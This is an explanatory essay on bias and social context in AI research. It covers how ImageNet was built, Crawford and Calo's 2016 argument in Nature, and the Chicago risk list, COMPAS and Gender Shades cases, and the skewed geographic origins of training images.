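# Blind spots in AI research: social context, bias and the politics of training datasets

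## How an image dataset is made, and where social choices enter

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. To build a system that recognises objects in photographs, engineers gather photographs, label them and let a program find the patterns that link the images to the labels, instead of writing rules for the task. The collection therefore largely determines what the system can recognise and how well it works for different groups of people. Its makers decide which categories it contains and where the pictures come from. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of technology, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in the journal *Nature* that AI researchers were neglecting the effects of their systems on the people and institutions around them. Over the next ten years other scholars and some artists extended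 the argument to datasets, and dataset makers responded, in some cases by changing or withdrawing their datasets. Most of this work concerned images, and much of it concerned one dataset, ImageNet.

### Learning from labelled examples

A person can spot a cat at a glance but cannot write down all the rules for doing so. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that machine learning is appealing because programmers, who cannot write these rules by hand, can instead give the computer many pictures in which someone has already identified the objects. This method is called supervised learning. Each example pairs an input, here a photograph, with a label, the word or category that the model learns to predict. Ciston (2025), in a guide to working with datasets, gives the simplest case, in which a picture of a dog is paired with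 the word "dog" and a picture of a cat with the word "cat".

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The model is a formula, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that turns this list into a probability for each label in a fixed set. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the model's first answers are random too. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, looks up the label that came with it, and nudges each adjustable number in the direction that would have given that label a higher probability. It goes through the whole collection this way many times. Training lowers the average penalty per photograph, which is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

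This procedure counts an answer as correct if it matches the label in the dataset, without checking whether the label is sensible. The model can only choose from its list of labels, so one with only "cat" and "dog" will divide its probability between them even for a photograph of a bridegroom. It will also use any visual cue that helps to predict the label in the training pictures, including cues that a person would call irrelevant. To find out whether the model has learned something general, developers try it on test data, which are labelled pictures that they kept out of training.

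### Why a benchmark steers a field

A dataset becomes a benchmark when many research groups adopt the same test data and the same score. Hardt, one of the textbook's three authors, reduces the process to a few steps in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers split the data in two, allow any method on the training part, rank the models on the test part, and let the models' builders compete.

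ImageNet's makers ran such a competition every year from 2010 to 2017. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers published training images with labels and test images without them, and entrants sent their predictions to a server for scoring. The withheld labels were the ground truth, the labels a project treats as correct, and each image had exactly one. Since a photograph can show several things, an entry could offer five labels per image and was counted wrong only if none of them matched. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, 2017), a retrospective by two of the dataset's makers, reports that the best error rate by this measure fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016.

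Researchers need a shared test set because a model's accuracy on one set of images does not carry over to another. In *Datasets*, another chapter of the textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by a margin that matched about five years of progress, but the models kept nearly the same order. A group that reported 90 per cent accuracy on its own photographs would therefore have told other groups very little. Hardt regards the stability of these rankings as the main thing that benchmarks have given the field. He cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to resemble ImageNet only in size. The well-known models, trained on it from scratch, came out in the same order.

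This reliability makes benchmarks influential. Researchers get attention for a new method by beating the best score, so they work on whatever the benchmark contains. ImageNet's competition included 120 breeds of dog, and Hardt recalls companies competing seriously to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. Engineers also adapt models trained on ImageNet to other tasks, which spreads the dataset's influence well beyond the competition. Orr and Kang (2024) consider it almost impossible to think of a recognised machine-learning task separately from the benchmark that represents it, and Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) write in *Data and its (dis)contents* that a small number of benchmarks guide the goals and values of the whole research community.

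Computer-vision research concentrates on a small share of datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that, across Papers With Code, a public index of research results, the most popular 5 per cent of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95 per cent. The paper that introduced ImageNet had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). A decision that a few people made while building such a dataset can therefore affect thousands of later projects whose authors never considered it.

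### Building ImageNet

Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, wanted to move her field's attention from models to data. Labelled image collections were small at the time. Caltech101 held 9,000 images, and PASCAL VOC, the main benchmark, held 30,000. Li's team aimed to illustrate most of the nouns in English.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, first had to decide which categories of things their dataset would include. They took these from WordNet, a database that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues had built at Princeton. WordNet groups synonyms into synsets, each of which stands for one concept, so "car" and "automobile" share a synset while the two meanings of "bank" do not. It then links the synsets by the relation "is a": a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, a dog is a canine, and so on up to mammal and beyond. This forms a taxonomy, an ordered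 set of categories into which a dataset sorts its examples. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and the researchers planned to fill most of them with 500 to 1,000 images each. Their first release had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, under twelve branches such as mammal, vehicle, furniture and fruit, with a branch for people added later.

Using WordNet, a ready-made word list, saved Li's team years of work, but it left the choice of concepts to people who had compiled the list for other purposes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that WordNet's compilers had taken words from thesauri and other older sources, so ImageNet inherited occupations that no longer exist. Li's team removed synsets whose definitions marked them as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or slurs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study by members of the ImageNet team, concedes that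 this filter was imperfect. The insulting categories that remained set off a public dispute ten years later.

Next, the team collected pictures by typing each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. An engine would return only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so they added words from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After deleting duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average. Only about 10 per cent of the results of such searches showed the right thing. Apart from the team's queries, the pool depended on what people had chosen to put online, the words and languages they used to describe it, and how search companies ranked it.

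People had to check the images and remove the wrong ones. The first plan was to hire undergraduates. Li and Deng later explained that having three people check each of 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 synsets, at two images a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years of work for one person without a break. They considered letting algorithms do part of the sorting but decided against it because they thought a dataset made by machines could be no better than the best algorithms of its day. They settled on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can post small paid tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part as annotators. Researchers later studied their pay and working conditions.

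A worker saw a concept, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Workers only accepted or rejected a word that the team had already paired with an image, and nobody asked them what they saw in it.

The workers often disagreed. Deng and colleagues show how six people answered when asked whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, four to another, and three to the last. The team therefore required more votes for harder concepts. For each synset, they had at least ten workers vote on each image in a random sample. They used those votes to calculate how likely an image was to show the concept after any given run of answers. They then collected votes on each remaining image until that probability passed a preset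 threshold.

| Votes so far | Probability that the image is good, "cat" | Probability that the image is good, "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |

An image counts as "good" here if a majority of annotators accepted it, so the ground truth is what annotators agreed on. For some synsets no picture won a majority, and the dataset's creators concluded that such concepts, for example "two-year-old horse", are hard to show in a picture. An independent group checked 80 synsets and found 99.7 per cent of the images correct. However, that check covered mammals and vehicles, for which a right answer usually exists, so it doesn't show whether labels for a person's character or occupation are accurate. Paullada and colleagues note that when Recht's team rebuilt the test set, the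 same procedure produced vastly different datasets depending on the threshold for agreement among annotators.

By August 2014 ImageNet had grown to 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts, but the yearly contest used only 1,431,167 images of 1,000 concepts, counting training and test pictures together. In 2010 the organisers drew the categories at random from the concepts then available and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them because entrants now also had to mark where the object was in the picture, which is hard to do for "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they swapped 90 categories for dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and after that the list stayed fixed.

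The two versions of ImageNet differ most in their treatment of people. The full dataset has 2,832 categories of people, which hold about 8 per cent of its images, whereas the contest version has three (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Yang and colleagues add that researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean the contest version. A finding about one version may not hold for the other, and most models described as trained on ImageNet were never trained with the other 2,829 categories of people as labels.

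### Two senses of bias, two kinds of harm

In statistics, an estimate *θ̂* is biased if its average value differs from the true value *θ*, and the bias is E[*θ̂*] − *θ*. For example, if a shop's predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early, its predictions are statistically biased (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan). Social bias means systematic differences in how a system treats or depicts groups of people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share among white residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen areas by efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. The finding and Amazon's reply can both be true, since a system can estimate costs without statistical error and still divide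 a city along racial lines. A model that reproduces the patterns in its training data will also reproduce the social ones. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists seven points at which harm can enter, from data collection to deployment, so the dataset is one source among several.

Crawford discussed the two senses together in a December 2017 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (reported in Gizmodo, 2017). She also distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a person or group, as when a bank's software repeatedly rejects women's mortgage applications. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a person or group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Some image-tagging systems,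 for instance, systematically tag pictures of female doctors as "nurse". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* and trace the distinction to a 2017 paper by Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

In the nurse example, if long hair is common among the people in pictures labelled "nurse", a model learns to treat long hair as evidence for the label. Katzman and colleagues argue that the list of labels can also do harm, because a classifier with two gender labels is built on the beliefs that there are only two genders and that both are visible in a photograph. Computer-vision systems are seldom used to allocate loans or jobs, so the researchers expect the harms to be mainly representational, meaning damage to the standing of a whole group rather than a loss to one person. Such damage is harder to count than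 refused mortgages.

Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Crawford's example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads for criminal background checks. The ads are a representational harm, and an employer who sees them beside an applicant's name may then refuse the job. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford also placed representational harm at the root of every allocative harm. Sweeney's study shows how one can cause the other, but not that refusals of loans or jobs always begin that way.

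## 2016: Crawford and Calo's argument in Nature

The article grew out of four public workshops on AI that the White House co-hosted in 2016. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists their subjects as law and governance (Seattle, 24 May), AI for social good (Washington, 7 June), safety and control (Pittsburgh, 28 June) and the near-term social and economic effects of AI (New York, 7 July). Crawford and Calo helped to organise the workshops. The University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016) lists Calo as a speaker and as co-director of the Tech Policy Lab, which organised the Seattle meeting with the university's law school. Crawford ran the New York meeting with Meredith Whittaker, then at Google. The AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium* page describes a closed day for a hundred experts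 on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, followed by a free public evening. That meeting led to the first AI Now report and, in 2017, to the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI.

The government published its conclusions, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016. It had asked the public for comments and received 161, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some dealt with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised in a book of that name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of such systems, reprinted a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, responding for AAAI, a scientific society for AI,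 wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of the idea. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to keep a learning system from resisting when people interrupt it. The report was closer to the sceptics' view. Its committee expected AI with a person's full range of abilities to be at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It advised the government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while funding some longer-term research.

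### Three responses and a fourth

Crawford and Calo (2016) published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in the same week. They begin by noting that doctors, judges, banks, law firms and employers were already using AI systems, many of them barely tested, and that there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect a population over time. They mention engineers' hopes that AI could reduce human prejudice, and they do not argue that it will make worse decisions than people. They worry about who is harmed, since studies had found that in some settings the harm fell mostly on groups already disadvantaged by race, gender or income.

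Companies, designers and commentators had reacted to such worries in three ways. Crawford and Calo call one of them "deploy and comply". A company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes whatever causes a scandal. Google adjusted its image recognition in 2015 after the software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its ban on pictures of naked children after an outcry over its removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack. Such fixes can be quick, but they come after the harm, and nothing obliges a company to look for harms that cause no outcry. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others had just formed the Partnership on AI to develop shared standards. Crawford and Calo thought such industry bodies could fall short if they included too few independent critics, and they objected that companies could still test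 systems on the public without sustained research into the effects.

In "values in design", designers use methods pioneered by scholars such as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum to identify the people a product will affect, ask them in focus groups what they care about, and build the answers into the product. Crawford and Calo want AI developers to do more of this. But they argue that the approach tends to assume that someone will build the system, so it gives less help in deciding whether to build it at all, or when a prototype is too unreliable for a hospital or a courtroom.

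Thought experiments had received the most public attention. Commentators had discussed superintelligence and had revived the trolley problem of 1967, applying it to self-driving cars. In that problem, a person can let a runaway trolley kill five men or divert it so that it kills one. Crawford and Calo find this approach too narrow, because a city that solved the puzzle would still not know whether to invest in autonomous cars or public transport, how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, or how the cars would affect congestion and jobs.

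A company could adopt all three responses, by obeying the law, consulting its future customers and discussing trolley problems, and still never measure what happened to the people on whom it used its system. Crawford and Calo therefore propose social-systems analysis, which "thinks through all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties", from conception and design to deployment and regulation. Researchers would ask how AiCure, an app that checks whether patients take their medicine and reports to their doctors, changes the relationship between patients and doctors. They would also ask whether crime predictions from past police data lead to overpolicing of marginalised communities, and why wealthy investors have a right to an explanation of financial decisions when poor loan applicants do not. As a first step, Crawford and Calo want research into how differences in communities' access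 to information, wealth and basic services shape the data on which AI systems train. The later work on image datasets took up this question. They also call for philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to take part, and for governments, foundations and companies to fund much more of this work.

### The Chicago list

Crawford and Calo's fullest example is from Chicago, where police used what the article calls "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. They cite *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by three RAND Corporation researchers, as evidence that the maps made certain people more likely to be police targets without reducing crime. The evaluation concerns a list of names, the Strategic Subjects List.

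A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology made the first version from arrest records. For each person with a record, the team counted later homicide deaths among people arrested with that person, and among people arrested with those people. Recent arrests counted for more, and the estimated risk rose faster than the count. Police staff then vetted the names, and in March 2013 they put 426 people on the list. District commanders received the list with almost no instructions. The RAND researchers observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

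To estimate the list's effect, Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on it with similar people whom the police had left off. They drew the comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, weighted to resemble the 426 in age, arrest history and, as nearly as possible, risk score. Over the following year, people on the list were victims of shootings and homicides about as often as the comparison group. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Police arrested people on the list for shootings 2.88 times as often as the comparison group, but that ratio is based on only nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. People on the list were also 39 per cent more likely to have a recorded contact with the police. The extra contact did not account for the arrests, which the department explained by saying that officers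 looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The city's homicides had started to fall before the list existed, and the list made no detectable difference to the trend.

This supports a narrower conclusion than the article's. The first version of the list, which had hardly any prevention programme attached, brought more police contact and no measurable protection. Saunders and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy and could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the police had not carried it out.

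The later versions covered far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Anyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received one, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, while a gunshot victim with no arrest did not. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. An arrest raised the score even without a conviction, and a person who received a police warning because of a score could face harsher charges at the next arrest. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed 16.3 per cent as gang members. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department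 announced that it was already using version 5, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, having received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

The inspector general's review is close to what Crawford and Calo had asked for, since it examined how the police records were produced, what an arrest can indicate, and who was using the scores. But it came about seven years after the police began using such models, and it depended on access to internal dashboards and staff that few university researchers would get. Crawford and Calo had also asked whether police used similar techniques to predict misconduct by their own officers. Researchers, at least, had tried this. Saunders and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Ridgeway and MacDonald that used statistics to flag potentially problematic officers.

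### The pneumonia model

Crawford and Calo took their medical example from a 2015 study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. They wrote that a machine-learning technique for predicting complications of pneumonia worked well in most situations but "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home", even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana's team was describing experimental models from the 1990s, although Crawford and Calo's wording suggests that patients were already going home on the system's advice. One of the models had learned to rate asthma patients as low-risk. The developers noticed this and chose a simpler model for use with patients because they could not be sure what else the more complex ones had learned.

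The error arose because the hospital sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where most did well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of these patients would develop complications under ordinary care but only 5 per cent do in intensive care, and that 10 per cent of other patients develop them. The records then show a lower rate for asthma patients, so a model that fits the records perfectly will rank asthma patients as safer. That ranking is accurate for the past, when those patients received intensive care, but it becomes dangerous once doctors use it to decide who receives that care.

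Machine-learning researchers found this mistake without help from sociologists, so it is weak evidence of a blind spot among them. Caruana's team then built accurate models that show separately how much each factor raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a doctor can see asthma lowering it and object. But only someone who knew how the hospital admitted patients could explain why asthma appeared to lower the risk, and Crawford and Calo want to bring in that kind of knowledge. They say an analysis should also look at hospital guidelines and insurance policies, which could reveal problems that a readable model cannot. For example, if uninsured people with pneumonia stayed away from the hospital, they would leave no records, and no factor in the model would look strange. Crawford and Calo do not show that this happened.

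### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

The third example became the best known. COMPAS is a commercial score from Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based largely on a questionnaire. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

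| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 per cent of Black people (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white people (349 of 1,488) had a higher score. Crawford and Calo cite this finding. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who did have a new arrest, was more common for white defendants (48 per cent) than for Black defendants (28 per cent).

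In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. It based its defence partly on predictive parity, meaning that a higher score should be equally reliable whoever receives it. ProPublica's own counts support this fairly well. Among defendants with a higher score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. The reporters also found that the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 62 per cent of the time in both groups.

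Both sides used the same table, and both calculations are correct. Their results differ because the base rate (the share of a group with a new arrest) was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. A made-up example with a larger gap shows why this matters. It has two groups of 100 people and a score that flags some of them as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
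| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom the score missed | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Share of people without a new arrest whom the score flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of future arrests in each. Yet a person who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Flagging 32 such people in group B instead of 8 would remove the difference, but then only 12 of the 44 flags there, or 27 per cent, would be correct. Flagging fewer people in group A could also remove it, but to flag only 10 per cent of those who stay out of trouble there while keeping 60 per cent of flags correct, the score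 would have to miss 85 per cent of the group's future arrests.

The general rule is an identity. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of future arrests that the score misses, then the share of harmless people who carry a flag is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ unless every flag is correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved versions of this conflict soon after the dispute began. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it cannot make them equal in every sense at once while the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

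Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters had dropped people they could not follow for two years, but kept those who had already reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the dataset and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates ProPublica relied on, because those are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It does lower the share of flags that are correct, the measure the company used in its defence. The dataset was by then perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and Barenstein knew of nobody who had pointed out the mistake in the three years since its release.

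The proofs and the corrected file cannot show whether arrests are a good measure of crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap in base rates reflects patrols, which distorts both the company's measure and ProPublica's. Social-systems analysis can add what a statistician cannot learn from the file alone. To find out how much of the gap comes from policing, researchers would need evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys of victims or studies of where patrols go.

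### What the examples support

The article makes two empirical claims and one claim about what people ought to do, and the evidence for each differs. The first empirical claim is that researchers neglect the social effects of deployed systems. Crawford and Calo support it with the workshop discussions and their examples, but they do not count what researchers publish. The examples also count against the claim, because in each case somebody had studied the effects: criminologists in Chicago, computer scientists for pneumonia, and journalists for COMPAS. The examples show that such studies are possible and sometimes come late, but not how rare they were. Later researchers took up that question by examining large numbers of papers.

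The second empirical claim, that fear of the future distracts researchers from present harms, appears in the summary line above the article. In the text, Crawford and Calo write only that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate. Their own account gives reasons to doubt that the fear held researchers back. They point out that many researchers who dismiss the idea of runaway machine intelligence also support the use of barely tested systems in public institutions. If most of the field was sceptical of superintelligence, as Smith of AAAI told the White House, worry about it cannot explain much of what the field neglected. Commercial enthusiasm is a more likely cause, and the article quotes the head of IBM on a $2 trillion opportunity. Work on future risks also overlaps with work on present ones. Crawford and Calo mention Google's proposed "red button" for halting an AI system as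 an example of "deploy and comply", and Bostrom's institute recommended the research behind it to the White House for long-term safety. Whether attention to advanced AI is a distraction also depends on how far off such systems are, and in 2016 the government committee put them decades away.

The recommendation that funders pay for much more social-systems analysis depends on evidence that such work finds harms other methods miss and that people act on the findings, not on the second claim. The Chicago case is the strongest example, because the inspector general found problems in the records and in the use of the scores that RAND's comparison of outcomes could not have detected. It doesn't prove that the analysis would have stopped the programme sooner, because the department decided to end it as the grant money ran out and before the inspector general published the review.

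A harder objection is that no study can trace all possible effects on all parties. A risk score may affect a defendant's family, employer and neighbourhood, and later the next version of the score through new arrest records. Crawford and Calo give no rule for when to stop. In practice, researchers limit a study by choosing a population, a period and a comparison. Saunders and colleagues studied 426 people over one year and measured a handful of outcomes, so they could reach a result but could not say anything about trust in the police. Researchers could sensibly start by asking the people affected which effects they fear most, as Crawford and Calo suggest for neighbourhood policing, and measure those first. Deciding what to leave out would still be a judgement that critics can dispute.

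### Impact assessments since 2016

Governments have mostly used a list of questions to set the boundary. In April 2018, AI Now proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies, modeled on the environmental assessments done before large building projects. An agency would disclose a planned system and let outside experts examine it.

Canada went furthest early on. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use, and to publish the result. Officials answer about a hundred questions on the decision, the data and the people affected, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The requirement is still in force in 2026, but it doesn't cover private companies, provincial governments or most local police.

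Article 27 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies, and some private users such as lenders that score credit, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what they will do if the harm occurs. This is a far smaller task than considering every effect on every party. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

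The United States has no general law of this kind. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI for high-impact decisions. It gave them a year to comply and allowed waivers. The Council of Europe and the standards body ISO have published methods that anyone can choose to use.

Officials and companies can now choose among several lists of questions, which overlap a good deal. Most of the answers are forecasts that the system's user writes before launch, often without an outside check. Canadian departments must also monitor results afterwards, but they choose the method. Crawford and Calo found no way to assess lasting effects on a population, and no government has prescribed one. RAND's matched comparison in Chicago is one candidate. RAND published it more than three years after the police's first list, and by then the police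 were using another version.

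## 2017 to 2018: measured errors are traced to skewed data

Crawford and Calo had asked for research into how differences between communities shape the data used to train AI systems, but they proposed no way to measure this. Over the next two years, computer scientists began to count who appeared in image datasets and to compare commercial software's error rates for different groups of people.

### Gender Shades

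Several companies sold software that reports whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, investigated whether it worked equally well for everyone. They first examined two existing face benchmarks. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A and 7.4 per cent of Adience. A program could misclassify all of them and still score above 92 per cent on either benchmark.

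Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and most people in the three African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to sort skin into six types and judge the risk of skin cancer. A label based on a photograph can easily be one step off, so the researchers compared only the lighter half of the scale with the darker half. Because the software classified faces only as male or female, they did the same, using each person's name, title and portrait.

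In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They included a Chinese product because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face-recognition systems tended to do better on faces from their own regions.

| Share of faces labelled with the wrong sex, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
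| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The companies could have advertised 88 to 94 per cent accuracy by publishing only the bottom row. Chance cannot explain the gaps, since IBM's software misclassified about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Skin colour alone cannot explain them either, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones.

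Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs could explain the errors. Default camera settings often suit lighter skin, and the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others. They therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker skin. In this group, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 36.0 per cent for Face++ and 33.1 per cent for IBM. All three services labelled every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but the group included only 27 such women, so the true error rate could have been as high as about 10 per cent.

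This makes photo quality an unlikely main cause but doesn't identify the real one. None of the companies had disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the data contained too few examples of certain face shapes, or of certain ways of presenting as a woman, that often go with darker skin. They inferred this from the pattern of errors and the skew in public benchmarks.

### The same companies a year later

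Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. IBM's software still misclassified about 17 per cent of darker-skinned women. They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4 per cent for Amazon and 22.5 per cent for Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

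The contrast suggests that public naming pushed the three companies to act, but Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not compare rates of improvement. IBM and Microsoft implied that better training data had made the difference. They didn't publish the data, so changes to the models may have contributed too. Better accuracy in telling men from women is also weak evidence about other uses of face software. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

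The error rates in the table are now historical. IBM has left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

### Where the pictures come from

ImageNet was public, so researchers could look for skew in the data directly. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google used web addresses and surrounding text to infer which countries the pictures came from in ImageNet and in Open Images, Google's own collection of about nine million images. Around 45 per cent of the ImageNet pictures they could locate came from the United States, as did more than 32 per cent of those in Open Images. China and India, the two most populous countries, supplied about 1 and 2 per cent respectively of the located pictures in each dataset. The team located roughly two million pictures in Open Images and a smaller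 share of ImageNet, and the rest may have a different mix of countries. ImageNet's makers had translated their queries into four languages, three of them European.

To see whether the skew affected performance, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of certain categories, including bridegrooms, from communities they identified with. Models trained on ImageNet and Open Images were far less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test pictures. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". The team also collected web photographs from 15 countries. The Open Images model was confident about American bridegrooms but much less consistent about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

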